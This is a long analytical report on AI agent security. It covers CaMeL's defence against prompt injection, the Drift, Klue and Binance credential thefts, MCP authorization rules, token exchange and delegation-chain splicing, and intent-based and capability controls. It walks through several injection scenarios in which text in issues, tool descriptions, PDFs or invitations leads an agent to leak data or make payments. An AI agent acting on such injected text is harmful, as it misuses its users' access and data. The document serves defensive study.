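In Invariant's demonstration, the owner asked only to see the open issues of the public repository. CaMeL's plan would fetch the issues, have the quarantined model summarize them, and show the result. The attacker's issue could distort the summary, but the plan has no step that opens a private repository or creates a pull request, and text in an issue cannot add one. In the Azure DevOps case, the attacker's comment could likewise make the review too favourable, but it could not send the agent to another project's wiki.

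The labels matter when the user's own request involves both kinds of repository. Suppose the owner asks the agent to answer a public issue with the help of notes in a private repository. Write R(*v*) for the set of people who may read a value *v*. A value that combines an issue *i* with a private note *p* should be readable only by people who may read both:

R(*i* and *p*) = R(*i*) ∩ R(*p*).

Everyone may read the issue but only the owner may read the note, so only the owner may read a value that combines them. A sensible policy allows a call to publish a value only if everyone who would see it is allowed to read it. Anyone can see a public pull request, so the policy denies the call. It would allow a reply based on the issue alone. Invariant's rule of one repository per session would have blocked the agent from opening the private notes, even to answer the owner privately.

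The policy blocks the note even if the owner wants to publish it, in which case someone has to grant an exception. Someone must also write the policies and label the data correctly, which can be considerable work for a company with many connectors.

CaMeL is also less useful when the user cannot say in advance what should happen. The planning model can make a plan if an owner asks for a summary of the issues, but not if the owner asks the agent to do whatever the issues require. The steps for that request are in strangers' text, which the planning model is not allowed to read.

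Malicious tool descriptions are harder to handle than issues. The planning model needs information about which tools exist and what they do. If that information came from the fact tool's altered description, the attacker's text would reach the one model that CaMeL relies on and could shape the plan. The labels might still prevent the leak, since a policy could block chats from being sent to a number that is not among their permitted readers. But a company using CaMeL would have to check its tools' descriptions before they reach the planning model.

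*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with other defences. A sandbox can limit which services an agent contacts, but if it permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from. It also works without changes to the language model, which suits companies that rent their models.

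The same analysis identifies writing the plans in Python as a weakness. Python determines the types of values only while a program runs, and errors can divert the program onto a different path. Both make it hard to analyse a plan beforehand and guarantee where its information will go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points to FlowCaml, an older programming language that checks the flow of information before a program starts. *CaMeLoT* pursues the same aim with temporal logic, a formal way to state what must or must not happen as a program runs. If a plan would publish the owner's private notes, an advance check could reject it before the agent opens either repository. CaMeL's original policy denies the call only when the plan reaches it, after part of the work is done.

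## Salesloft Drift and Klue: stolen connector tokens used at customers' services

Defences such as CaMeL control what an agent does with its connectors, but they don't stop a thief who copies a connector's stored token and uses it without the agent. Criminals did this in August 2025 with tokens from the software vendor Salesloft, and in June 2026 with tokens from another vendor, Klue. In both cases they broke into the vendor, then used its tokens to read the records of many of its customers.

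### The Drift theft

The company Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales and marketing. Drift connects to the systems where its customers keep their sales records, mainly Salesforce, an online service for managing customer relations. Each customer approves the connection, and Salesloft stores the resulting tokens so Drift can work unattended.

According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025. It also confirmed that they stole the tokens that connected Drift to other applications, including Salesforce and Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for organizations. The intrusion therefore began at least four months before the first known theft from a customer.

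That theft took place on 8 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers used the tokens at Salesforce until at least 18 August. They counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. Then they searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service.

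Google's researchers judge that the attackers mainly wanted such credentials. Support cases are a good place to look for them because people often paste keys or passwords into their requests. A key found there could open a cloud account that was never connected to Drift, even one belonging to another organization. For example, if a bank sends its software supplier an AWS key in a support request and the supplier uses Drift, the attackers can try the key on the bank's cloud account, although the bank has no dealings with Salesloft.

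Larsen and colleagues document the attackers' search for secrets but do not describe a specific break-in that resulted from it, so there is better evidence of the attackers' intention than of their success. MWE reports that some of the affected companies thought the attackers wanted contact and support information for later attacks. The attackers may have wanted both, since the same export contains credentials for breaking in and names for a convincing phishing message.

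Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though an organization whose token was exposed did not necessarily lose data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives a similar order of magnitude.

At first the theft seemed to affect only the Salesforce connection, and Salesloft indicated that customers without it were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, another of the product's connections, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. For almost three weeks after the email was read, a company that used Drift only for email would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

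### Valid tokens from unfamiliar addresses

CyberInsider notes that the attackers used valid credentials of the kind customers grant when they set up Drift. Salesforce received a genuine token for an approved application, so it did not require a password or a second factor. Its logs would have shown the attackers' activity under the account that the customer used to connect Drift, which was normally used largely to read customer records.

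This is a case of an unverified caller, because Drift's tokens worked for anyone who had them. That fits Salesforce's position that its core platform had no vulnerability, since the platform correctly enforced a rule that accepted any caller with a token.

The traffic was less ordinary in other ways. Of the 20 network addresses that Google published, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that conceals where its users connect from. One of the attackers' programs used a label that referred to fetching data from multiple Salesforce organizations. A customer that accepted Drift's token only from Salesloft's own servers would probably have blocked most of these requests. But it would have needed a current list of Salesloft's addresses, and the connection would have failed whenever Salesloft moved a server without telling its customers.

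The attackers deleted the query jobs they had run, but this did not affect the logs. Customers could still search the logs for evidence of the theft, if they knew that requests under Drift's name might not have come from Drift.

### Revocation, bound tokens and narrower permissions

The authorization server that issued a token revokes it by marking it as invalid, and the service then rejects it. The server must also revoke any refresh token, or the thief could use it to renew access. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift. Salesforce also removed the application from its online store.

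The revocation came 12 days after the first known use of the tokens. It ended the attackers' access but could not recover the exported data, and any AWS key in that data would keep working until its owner replaced it. Google therefore urged affected organizations to search their records for exposed secrets and replace them. If Salesloft had discovered the intrusion in June, shut the attackers out and revoked the tokens then, it could have prevented the August thefts.

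Sender-bound tokens, which work only with a key that the rightful application holds, do not depend on anyone noticing a theft. One common design, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), works as follows:

1. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to the matching public key.
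3. For each later request, the application sends the token with a new signed statement that gives the request's destination and the time.
4. The service verifies the signature and checks that the key is the one tied to the token.

A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature, so the service rejects the request. Whether this would have stopped the Drift thefts depends on where Salesloft would have kept the private keys. Attackers who found the keys beside the tokens would have taken both. If Salesloft had kept the keys in a hardware module that signs statements without releasing them, the attackers would have needed access to Salesloft's systems to make each request, and could not have taken the tokens away and used them through Tor.

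A vendor cannot introduce token binding alone, because the services must also issue and check bound tokens. If a company connects Drift to four services and only one supports binding, a thief can still use the other three tokens from anywhere.

Narrower permissions limit the loss even if a theft succeeds unnoticed. The best evidence is from Workspace, where the attackers could reach only those accounts within an organization whose owners or administrators had specifically connected them to Drift. In Salesforce, by contrast, the stolen tokens gave them access to users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases.

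A chat agent needs to look up accounts and contacts to recognize an existing customer, but it may not need the text of old support cases. If a company using the agent had withheld that text, the thieves could still have copied its sales contacts but would have lost a likely source of passwords and keys. Companies can often restrict permissions without waiting for the vendor, though they may have to learn by trial which features stop working. Narrower permissions are therefore the most practical of the three measures for these companies, while sender-bound tokens would do more to make stolen tokens unusable.

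### The Klue theft

Ten months later, attackers stole tokens from Klue, which sells an AI platform for gathering information about competitors. Its Battlecards product gives sales staff short reference documents and connects to Salesforce, among other services. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Klue lists 500 customers, including Adobe, Dell and Shopify. The site compares the incident with Drift and with another 2025 case involving Gainsight, a software company that Klue also lists as a customer.

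FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, states in its *Cybersecurity Alert* to member firms that Klue detected the breach on 12 June 2026. An attacker using the name Icarus had entered Klue's internal systems with the credential of a service account, which is meant for a program rather than a person. The attacker stole customers' tokens for connecting to services including Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Gong, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack, then tried to extort money from the affected organizations.

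If all 500 customers had connected all nine of those services, one break-in would have exposed 4,500 connections. The real number was certainly lower, because few companies use all nine. But a vendor's token store is still worth more to a thief than any one customer's password, because it holds tokens for many customers and services.

Accounts differ on how the attackers obtained the tokens. The security company Huntress, whose findings appear in ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), traced the entry to an old, unused test credential that still worked. The attackers then added code to Klue's system that collected tokens. Securitricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026) summarizes research by another security company, ReliaQuest, which reported that the attackers logged in through Klue's service accounts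 and generated tokens.

This difference affects the repair, because revoking every existing token does little good if the attackers can generate new ones or their code is still there to collect the replacements. Klue's response covered both possibilities. VPN Central's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse* reports that the company revoked credentials and tokens, removed the unauthorized code and disabled the connections that might be affected.

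Automated scripts used the tokens to extract data from Salesforce for about 24 hours. At times they made nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes, and some periods of extraction lasted more than six hours. An alert for unusual volume could plausibly have caught the theft in progress. An attacker could avoid such an alert by keeping the query volume within the range the real application needs, but the extraction would then take longer, and somebody might revoke the token before it finished.

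OneTrust, an affected customer, relayed Salesforce's finding that the unauthorized activity took place on 11 and 12 June. Salesforce disabled the Klue connection on 17 June, after the known theft had ended. Klue's own measures therefore probably stopped the theft, and Salesforce's step protected customers against a repeat. Salesforce told customers that the problem was "limited to Klue's app connection" and did not come from a vulnerability in its platform (The Hacker News (2026)). It had taken the same position on Drift.

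| | Drift | Klue |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' way in | Salesloft's development platform | A service-account credential; according to Huntress, an old test credential |
| Known misuse at Salesforce | 8 to at least 18 August 2025 | 11 to 12 June 2026 |
| Other connections exposed | Google Workspace and possibly any other service connected to Drift | At least eight services besides Salesforce |
| Vendor's response | Revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August | Revoked tokens after detecting the breach on 12 June |
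| Salesforce's response | Removed Drift from its store on 20 August | Disabled the connection on 17 June |
| Apparent purpose | Collecting credentials | Extortion |

Klue noticed the misuse much sooner, but within a day the thieves had taken data they could use for extortion. The permissions again determined what they could reach. OneTrust said its Klue connection gave access to sales records but not to the separate systems OneTrust's customers use.

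The thieves did not need to deceive a language model in either case, although both vendors sell AI products and CyberScoop's headline linked the Drift thefts to an AI agent. The stolen tokens would have worked equally well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. The two incidents are strong evidence that storing lasting access for hundreds of organizations in one place is dangerous, but they provide almost no evidence about how easily an outsider can talk an agent into misusing its access. AI products do add to the danger indirectly, because an agent becomes more useful with each service a customer connects, and each connection gives the vendor another token to protect.

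### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An AI tool did have a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, give the sequence from Binance's investigation:

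1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had altered. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the colleagues were.
2. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that did not exist. The supposed employer's coding test contained malicious software.
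3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer together with one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used one wallet developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

The first transfers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, that it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers did not need a key because the signing service could authorize transfers, and it acted on a request made with a trusted developer's credentials, much as Salesforce had acted on requests made with Drift's token.

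Binance also had trouble revoking access. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, because the attackers had used 50 signing transactions to change who could move the funds. Binance had to devise new procedures for withdrawing those permissions while the theft was going on, and the last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first. A company that has already tested how to revoke access can act faster, which matters when attackers can empty five wallets in four minutes.

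The AI tool played a part in the attackers' move from an engineer's computer to the systems of people who worked on the wallets, but it is much less clear how its access helped them. The Straits Times' account of the investigation does not identify the tool or describe its permissions. In late November, Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said that the theft might be connected with overly broad access that the company had granted while introducing internal AI tools. The final technical cause was still unsettled, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026).

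If the tool could reach the wallet developers' systems but the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled could not, the tool was a confused deputy, and checking the engineer's own permissions before each action would have blocked the step. If the engineer already had that access, the tool only saved the attackers some work, and the check would have let them through. Yi He's remark fits the first case better, but it is too tentative to establish which one occurred.

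Either way, the attackers may have used the tool just as the engineer would have. They could also have planted text to mislead its model, but Binance's sequence of events can be explained without this. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other means, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says that "none of it required a model".

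Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). This should shut out anyone who still has those credentials, but a new intruder could still use an internal AI tool in the same way unless Binance also restricts what the tool can reach.

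## Proposals for carrying the caller's identity through the chain

An internal tool like the one at Binance can check an engineer's own permissions only if the request identifies that engineer. A service further along a chain depends on every agent and connector before it to pass that identity on. Methods for passing it on range from a standard published in 2020 to drafts that no standards group has adopted yet.

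### MCP's authorization rules since 2024

MCP had no authorization rules when Anthropic launched it in November 2024, so developers decided for themselves whether and how to check callers. The history in the table comes from Dhamsania (2026), from *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, and from the protocol's own documents.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules |
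| March 2025 | Optional rules based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a document they publish on the web |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server answered them; dynamic client registration deprecated |

Authorization was optional in the Model Context Protocol's March 2025 version and still is, so the stricter rules apply only to developers who choose to implement authorization.

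The July 2026 version also removed sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) warns that a handle is only a string in the conversation, so injected text could get an agent to reveal one or use one the attacker supplied. A server that accepted a handle as proof of the caller's identity would repeat the mistake Grafana's server made with session identifiers. Servers should confirm on every request that the handle belongs to the caller.

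### Why a server may not pass on a token

If the calendar's MCP server forwarded the token from Dana's agent to the calendar service, the service would receive a token issued to the agent, with no sign that another program was presenting it. Both the MCP server and the calendar service would also have to accept the token, so a malicious MCP server could keep it and use it to open Dana's calendar at any time.

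MCP forbids servers to accept or pass on tokens meant for anyone else. Audience checks enforce the ban, using an OAuth extension called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707):

1. The client includes the MCP server's exact web address when it asks for Dana's approval, and again when it exchanges the code for a token.
2. The authorization server issues a token for that address.
3. The MCP server checks that the token names it as the audience, and otherwise rejects the request.

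If the MCP server forwards the token anyway, the protection depends on the calendar service also checking which service the token was meant for. The Model Context Protocol currently requires clients to send the address even to authorization servers that don't support the extension. Those servers may issue tokens without the right audience, which a compliant MCP server must refuse.

The ban stops a token from travelling too far, but it also stops the caller's identity from reaching the next service. The MCP server needs a second credential for the calendar service, and MCP does not fully specify how to get one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, OpenID Foundation, October 2025) calls this a significant challenge that developers often meet with custom solutions. If the second credential is a company key, the request to the calendar service no longer carries Dana's name.

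### What the July 2026 version requires on issuers

Dhamsania's article is inconsistent about the newest rule, the issuer check. Its table of versions lists the check as a requirement since July 2026, but its advice section tells readers to start checking before this becomes mandatory. The specification resolves the conflict. An authorization server *should* name itself in the response that carries the code, and a client *must* check the name whenever the response includes one.

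| Has the authorization server announced that it names itself? | Is the name in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the expected name |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the expected name |
| No | No | Proceed |

The client's check is therefore already mandatory, but the authorization server only "should" identify itself. A server that never does so still technically complies, and its clients go without the protection. According to the Model Context Protocol, a future version is expected to change the server's "should" to "must".

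Lauber (2026) proposed the check to prevent mix-ups between authorization servers, such as the attack that sent a victim's Dropbox code to an attacker's connector. The client records which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser. In the Dropbox case, it would have recorded the attacker's server. If Dropbox included its own name in the response, the two would not match, and the client would have to stop before sending the code anywhere.

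The two names must match character for character, and the client may not normalize them before comparing. The client must also take the recorded name from a validated description of the authorization server, because comparing a response with a false record proves nothing. A related rule forbids a client from using credentials issued by one authorization server at another.

### One request through token exchange

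Issuer and audience checks ensure that a token comes from the right source and goes to the right service. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardized in January 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade a token it has received for one it may use at the next service, so it fits well with MCP's ban on forwarding received tokens.

Take Dana's taxi fare again, and suppose that her company runs one authorization server which both agents and the payment service trust. For simplicity, the expense agent now calls the payment service directly:

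1. Dana signs in, and the calendar agent receives a token that names her as the subject, the person for whom the request is made.
2. The calendar agent sends this token to the authorization server with a second token that proves its own identity. It asks for a token for the expense agent.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy. It issues a new token that names Dana as the subject and the calendar agent as the actor.
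4. The expense agent does the same with the token it has received and its own proof of identity, and asks for a token for the payment service.
5. The payment service receives a token that names Dana and the expense agent, with the calendar agent listed as an earlier actor.

| Hop | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to calendar agent | Dana | – | – | Calendar agent |
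| Calendar agent to expense agent | Dana | Calendar agent | – | Expense agent |
| Expense agent to payment service | Dana | Expense agent | Calendar agent | Payment service |

An agent can also request fewer permissions at each token exchange. The expense agent doesn't need to read Dana's calendar, so its token can omit that permission. The expense agent can recognize the calendar agent from the token's actor field, and a signed agent card would help the calendar agent recognize the expense agent.

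Now suppose that the agents simply pass Dana's first token along. This works only if the token is valid everywhere or the receivers ignore its audience. The logs would differ as follows:

| Log kept by | Dana's token reused | Tokens exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent | Dana | Dana |
| Expense agent | Dana | Dana, through the calendar agent |
| Payment service | Dana | Dana, through the expense agent, after the calendar agent |

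With reused tokens, an investigator at the payment service cannot tell whether Dana ordered a payment herself. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at two in the morning because of injected text. The log shows a permitted export by an employee. The company also cannot block the agent without blocking the employee, but exchanged tokens would let it withdraw only the agent's right to act.

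These benefits depend on what the agent presents and how the authorization server is configured. If the calendar agent presents only Dana's token and no proof of its own identity, it can get only an impersonation token, and the log is no better than before. If it presents both, the server's policy still determines whether the new token names both Dana and the agent. The standard also lets programs exchange tokens without authenticating themselves, in which case anyone who stole one token could trade it for others.

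Another weakness is that revoking Dana's original token does not necessarily revoke the tokens derived from it, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Short lifetimes help, and in the standard's example the new token lasts one minute.

### Earlier actors, and proof that they took part

Under the standard, a service deciding on access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the recorded chain are "informational only". The payment service can therefore refuse Dana's order because it comes through the expense agent, but not because the calendar agent came earlier in the chain.

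A company can still enforce such a rule one step earlier. When the expense agent requests its token, it presents a token that names the calendar agent as the current actor, so the authorization server can refuse the exchange. In a chain of six agents, however, each check would cover only neighbouring agents, so no service would check the whole path.

The standard does not specify how to verify the path. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up shared on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026, points out that the entries for earlier actors are not individually signed. A compromised agent could present a user's token from one task with another agent's credential from a different task. Both would be genuine, and the authorization server is not required to check that they belong together. A server that skips this check would sign a token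 describing a delegation that never took place.

The write-up calls this attack critical for systems that rely on the chain, but it derives the attack from the text of the standard and reports no test on a working system. An attacker who has another agent's credential can already do considerable harm, though sender-bound tokens would make such a credential harder to steal. Still, the write-up is right that the integrity of earlier actors matters even when they are ignored, because investigators will rely on the log, and a forged chain could lead them to blame the wrong agent.

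An existing field gives partial protection. Dana's token can list which agents may act for her, and the authorization server can reject all others. This would not help if the compromised agent used the credential of another agent on the list. Several newer proposals therefore aim to make each step verifiable:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose.
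- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one way to describe actors in different kinds of token, so that the record survives a change of format.
- Darinor describes a draft from another IETF group under which every hop adds a signed receipt that leads back to the user's original consent.

### Identity grants and transaction tokens

Token exchange is easiest when one authorization server serves the whole chain. Dana's calendar agent and her file store may belong to different companies, each with its own. If both use her employer's identity provider, the service through which employees log in, the employer can connect them. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe how:

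1. Dana signs in to the agent through the identity provider, and the agent receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent presents the statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the file store.
3. If the employer's policy allows it, the identity provider issues a grant addressed to the file store's authorization server.
4. That server already trusts the identity provider for logins, so it accepts the grant and issues an access token.

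The pattern is informally called Cross-App Access. It lets the employer decide centrally which applications may connect, instead of leaving each employee to approve them. It also avoids the browser approval page that attackers used against token vaults. But the employer's policy now replaces Dana's choice, so one overly permissive rule can give an agent access to every employee's files. The method also does not work with services that do not trust the employer's identity provider, such as a supplier's service or a personal account.

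A request that enters a company's systems may pass through many internal programs. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token meant to preserve the user's identity, the identity of the programs involved and the context of the authorization throughout that chain. The design works inside one trusted domain, so it would suit two agents run by Dana's employer better than an agent run by an outside vendor.

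*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding two fields to the base design, which was not written specifically for agents. One field identifies the agent that performs the action, and the other identifies the person or system that set it to work.

| Proposal | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Wherever an authorization server supports it | Published standard since January 2020 |
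| Identity assertion grant | Applications that trust the same identity provider | Working group draft of 21 May 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Inside one trusted domain | Working group draft of 30 July 2026; the group has reached consensus |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Inside one trusted domain | Individual draft of May 2026, not adopted |
| Verifiable actor chains | Chains of token exchanges | Draft of June 2026 |
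| Actor profile | Several kinds of token | Draft of April 2026 |

The transaction tokens draft is the most advanced. The working group planned to send it for the next stage of review in December 2026. Publication as a standard would come later, and services would then have to adopt it.

### What the OpenID Foundation and the NSA recommend

South's paper recommends that agents use delegation instead of impersonating users, with separate identifiers for the user and the agent in every token. Permissions should narrow at each hop, in a way the next service can verify. South also advises companies to move access decisions out of individual agents and tools. One component, such as a gateway, should intercept each request, and a separate service should approve or deny it under a common policy. A developer who forgets a check then does less damage, but an error in the common policy affects everything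 behind the gateway.

The paper recommends that a company delete a compromised agent's identity as well as cancel its current tokens, because an agent that is still registered could obtain new ones. The company should also notify every connected service. These notices can arrive late, so South suggests limiting the number of times a credential can be used. If a token allows 5 operations, a thief can perform at most 5 with it, however long the company takes to notice.

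The NSA's guidance from May 2026 is less concerned with delegation and more with containing failures. It recommends that organizations:

- treat agents, tools, models and users as separate zones of trust, and not accept data from one zone in another without checking it
- sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them
- log every tool call with its parameters and the identities involved
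- keep tools for public data apart from tools for private data, and run servers that process private data locally where possible
- search their own networks regularly for MCP servers that lack authentication.

The agency notes that MCP leaves the lifetime and revocation of tokens largely to developers, and that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without new approval. The agency also complained that MCP does not link sessions to identities. That complaint is out of date because sessions were removed in July, but servers still need to identify their callers.

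A signature shows which program sent a request and that nobody has changed it since. But if injected text has already misled the agent, the agent will still sign the harmful request.

### A perfect chain and an unwanted payment

That caution applies to every proposal so far. In the first worked example, an outsider sent Dana an invitation containing a request to reimburse an invented expense, and she asked her agent to summarize her week. If every service used token exchange correctly, the payment service would accurately identify Dana as the subject, the expense agent as the actor and the calendar agent as the actor before it. It would still make a payment that Dana never wanted.

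SC Media's *After the identity fix*, also by Kale, makes the same objection using the example of an agent that summarizes a PDF. Hidden text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address and request a password reset. Every credential is valid and "the delegation chain is intact". Kale concludes that identity checks establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it.

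The objection is correct, but the identity chain is still useful. BodySnatcher and the token vaults failed because services did not identify their callers, and better identity information would have helped. Even in Dana's case, a company could forbid payments that come through an agent, but that rule would also block her genuine taxi claim, because the two requests have the same subject and the same actors. To tell them apart, a service needs evidence of what Dana asked for.

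Kale proposes a signed digest of the user's intention. The software around the model, rather than the model, combines a fingerprint of the original request with the operation that request calls for and signs the result. The digest accompanies every tool call, and the tool refuses any operation that does not match the digest. If Dana asked for a summary, the digest would permit reading, and the payment tool would refuse any call.

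The hard part is deriving the permitted operation from Dana's sentence. A fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the sentence, but it doesn't show what the sentence allows a payment tool to do. Some component has to interpret the sentence before reading any outside text, as the planning model does in data-flow defences such as CaMeL. An operation can also match the request but have the wrong details. If Dana did ask for a reimbursement, an invitation that changed the amount or the payee would pass unless the digest covered those too.

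Kale supports the idea with a test of a related system, VIGIL, which verifies actions before carrying them out. VIGIL reduced attack success by more than 22% compared with the best earlier defences of its kind. The result is encouraging for that general approach, but the test did not measure signed digests.

### Approving each action

The most direct way to confirm that Dana wants a payment is to ask her. South recommends doing this with a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent requests approval from the authorization server, which contacts Dana on her own device and can show a message describing the action. The agent can continue with other work while it waits. Because the request travels outside the conversation, an attacker who controls the conversation cannot answer it the way Costello did in ServiceNow's supervised mode.

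Kale similarly suggests splitting important actions into a draft step and a commit step. An agent may prepare a change of email address, but a separate tool must confirm it after checking the session's state, with human approval if the company wants it. Human approval should not be optional for the most harmful actions. If the second tool checks only that a recent draft exists, and the misled agent can call that tool too, injected text could make the agent carry out both steps.

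Frequent approvals take a lot of time. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which leads to hundreds of calls within seconds. If there were 300 calls and each approval took five seconds, the analyst would spend 25 minutes approving them. South expects people in this position to approve requests without reading them. South does not measure this, but it is plausible, and it is consistent with Invariant's users having switched off approvals for convenience.

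One compromise is to let routine actions through and ask only about unusual ones. This keeps the number of questions manageable, but it gives attackers a reason to make their requests look routine. For example, Dana might never be asked about an invented taxi fare of ordinary size.

### Permissions for one task

Dana could instead approve a task once, such as booking travel for a conference, and have the system translate it into narrow permissions that ordinary software enforces. South calls this intent-based authorization. An administrator can add fixed limits, such as a maximum budget.

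Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies this to purchases. The user's general instruction becomes a signed record called an intent mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, the user signs a second record for that purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent may create the second record itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first. These records are better evidence that somebody asked for an action than a chain of identities is, but their value depends on how precise the conditions are. A mandate to reimburse taxi fares up to $40 would stop an invented expense of $900, but might not stop one of $35.

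MCP's rules make it easy for a client to accumulate more permissions than a task needs. When a client lacks a permission, it should request a new token that covers that permission and all those it has requested before. Suppose Dana's agent reads her calendar on Monday, changes an event on Tuesday and deletes one on Thursday. By Friday its token may allow all three, even if she wants only a summary. The rule saves clients from repeatedly requesting permissions they have dropped, but a host that wants to limit permissions to one task has to start with a fresh, narrow request each time.

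### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, the capability, goes further. Nobody can forge one, and an agent that receives one does not use Dana's general rights at all. For the taxi fare, the calendar agent would receive a capability to file one claim for one receipt, payable to Dana, and would have no authority to pay an outsider.

In the earlier count, the outsider's invitation could reach 6 permissions with Dana's identity in the chain. If her request for a summary came with a capability only to read events, the total would fall to 2, counting the outsider's own permission to send invitations. If Dana had asked for the taxi fare, the agents would need to read events, read receipts, file a claim and send a payment, which with the outsider's own permission makes 5. The protection would then come from the limits inside each permission, such as the receipt, the amount and the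 payee, rather than from the number of permissions.

South names two token formats that work roughly this way, Macaroons and Biscuits. The holder of either kind of token can make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. The calendar agent could take a token for reading and claiming, make a copy that only allows claiming, and give the copy to the expense agent. Token exchange can narrow permissions too, but each step requires a call to the authorization server.

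That call takes time, but it lets the company stop the chain there. When copies are made offline, the issuer may not know which agents have them. If Dana withdraws the first agent's access, no mechanism immediately tells everyone further along the chain. South considers revocation in such systems largely unsolved. The draft Darinor describes would keep a central server in charge of delegation. It recommends token lifetimes of fifteen minutes, ties each token to a key and cancels all derived tokens when the first is cancelled. This design gives up some of the independence that makes capabilities attractive, but gives a company control it is likely to want for payments.

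Capabilities also need someone to choose their limits. In Hardy's example, the user supplied only the name of the output file, and the compiler used its own permission to write there. With a capability, the user would have supplied the file and the right to write to it together. Dana could do something similar by selecting the taxi receipt on her screen. If she types a vague request, software must work out what authority it implies, and if it grants too much, injected text can exploit the excess. A narrow capability still protects Dana better than an approval she gives without reading, because the limit holds even when she is not paying attention. Including her identity and the agent's in the same token would also preserve the log.

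### Adoption in late 2026

Some products already implement parts of this. According to Darinor, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID added a flow in 2026 that lets an agent act for a user under the agent's own identity, and Anthropic's developer platform has accepted short-lived identities from customers' systems since June. Darinor also writes that most agent software has never used token exchange, but gives no count.

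Kale reports that all four main toolkits supported MCP's newest rules, the July version, on the day of release, and that companies such as Sentry and Linear began using them right away. But toolkit support only makes the checks available. Most of the internet-facing servers in Padilla's July measurements did not use OAuth at all, and a server without tokens has no audience to check and nothing to exchange. MCP's policy also keeps deprecated features such as dynamic registration for at least twelve months, so older arrangements will persist for some time.

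The proposals are most likely to work inside a single company. South judged existing methods effective for an agent that uses several tools under one identity provider, and a company with a suitable authorization server can already add token exchange between its own agents. Carrying the caller's identity is harder when an agent passes work to another organization's agent, because the two organizations must agree on how to name actors, whom to trust and how to announce a revocation. Most proposals for settling these points are still drafts.
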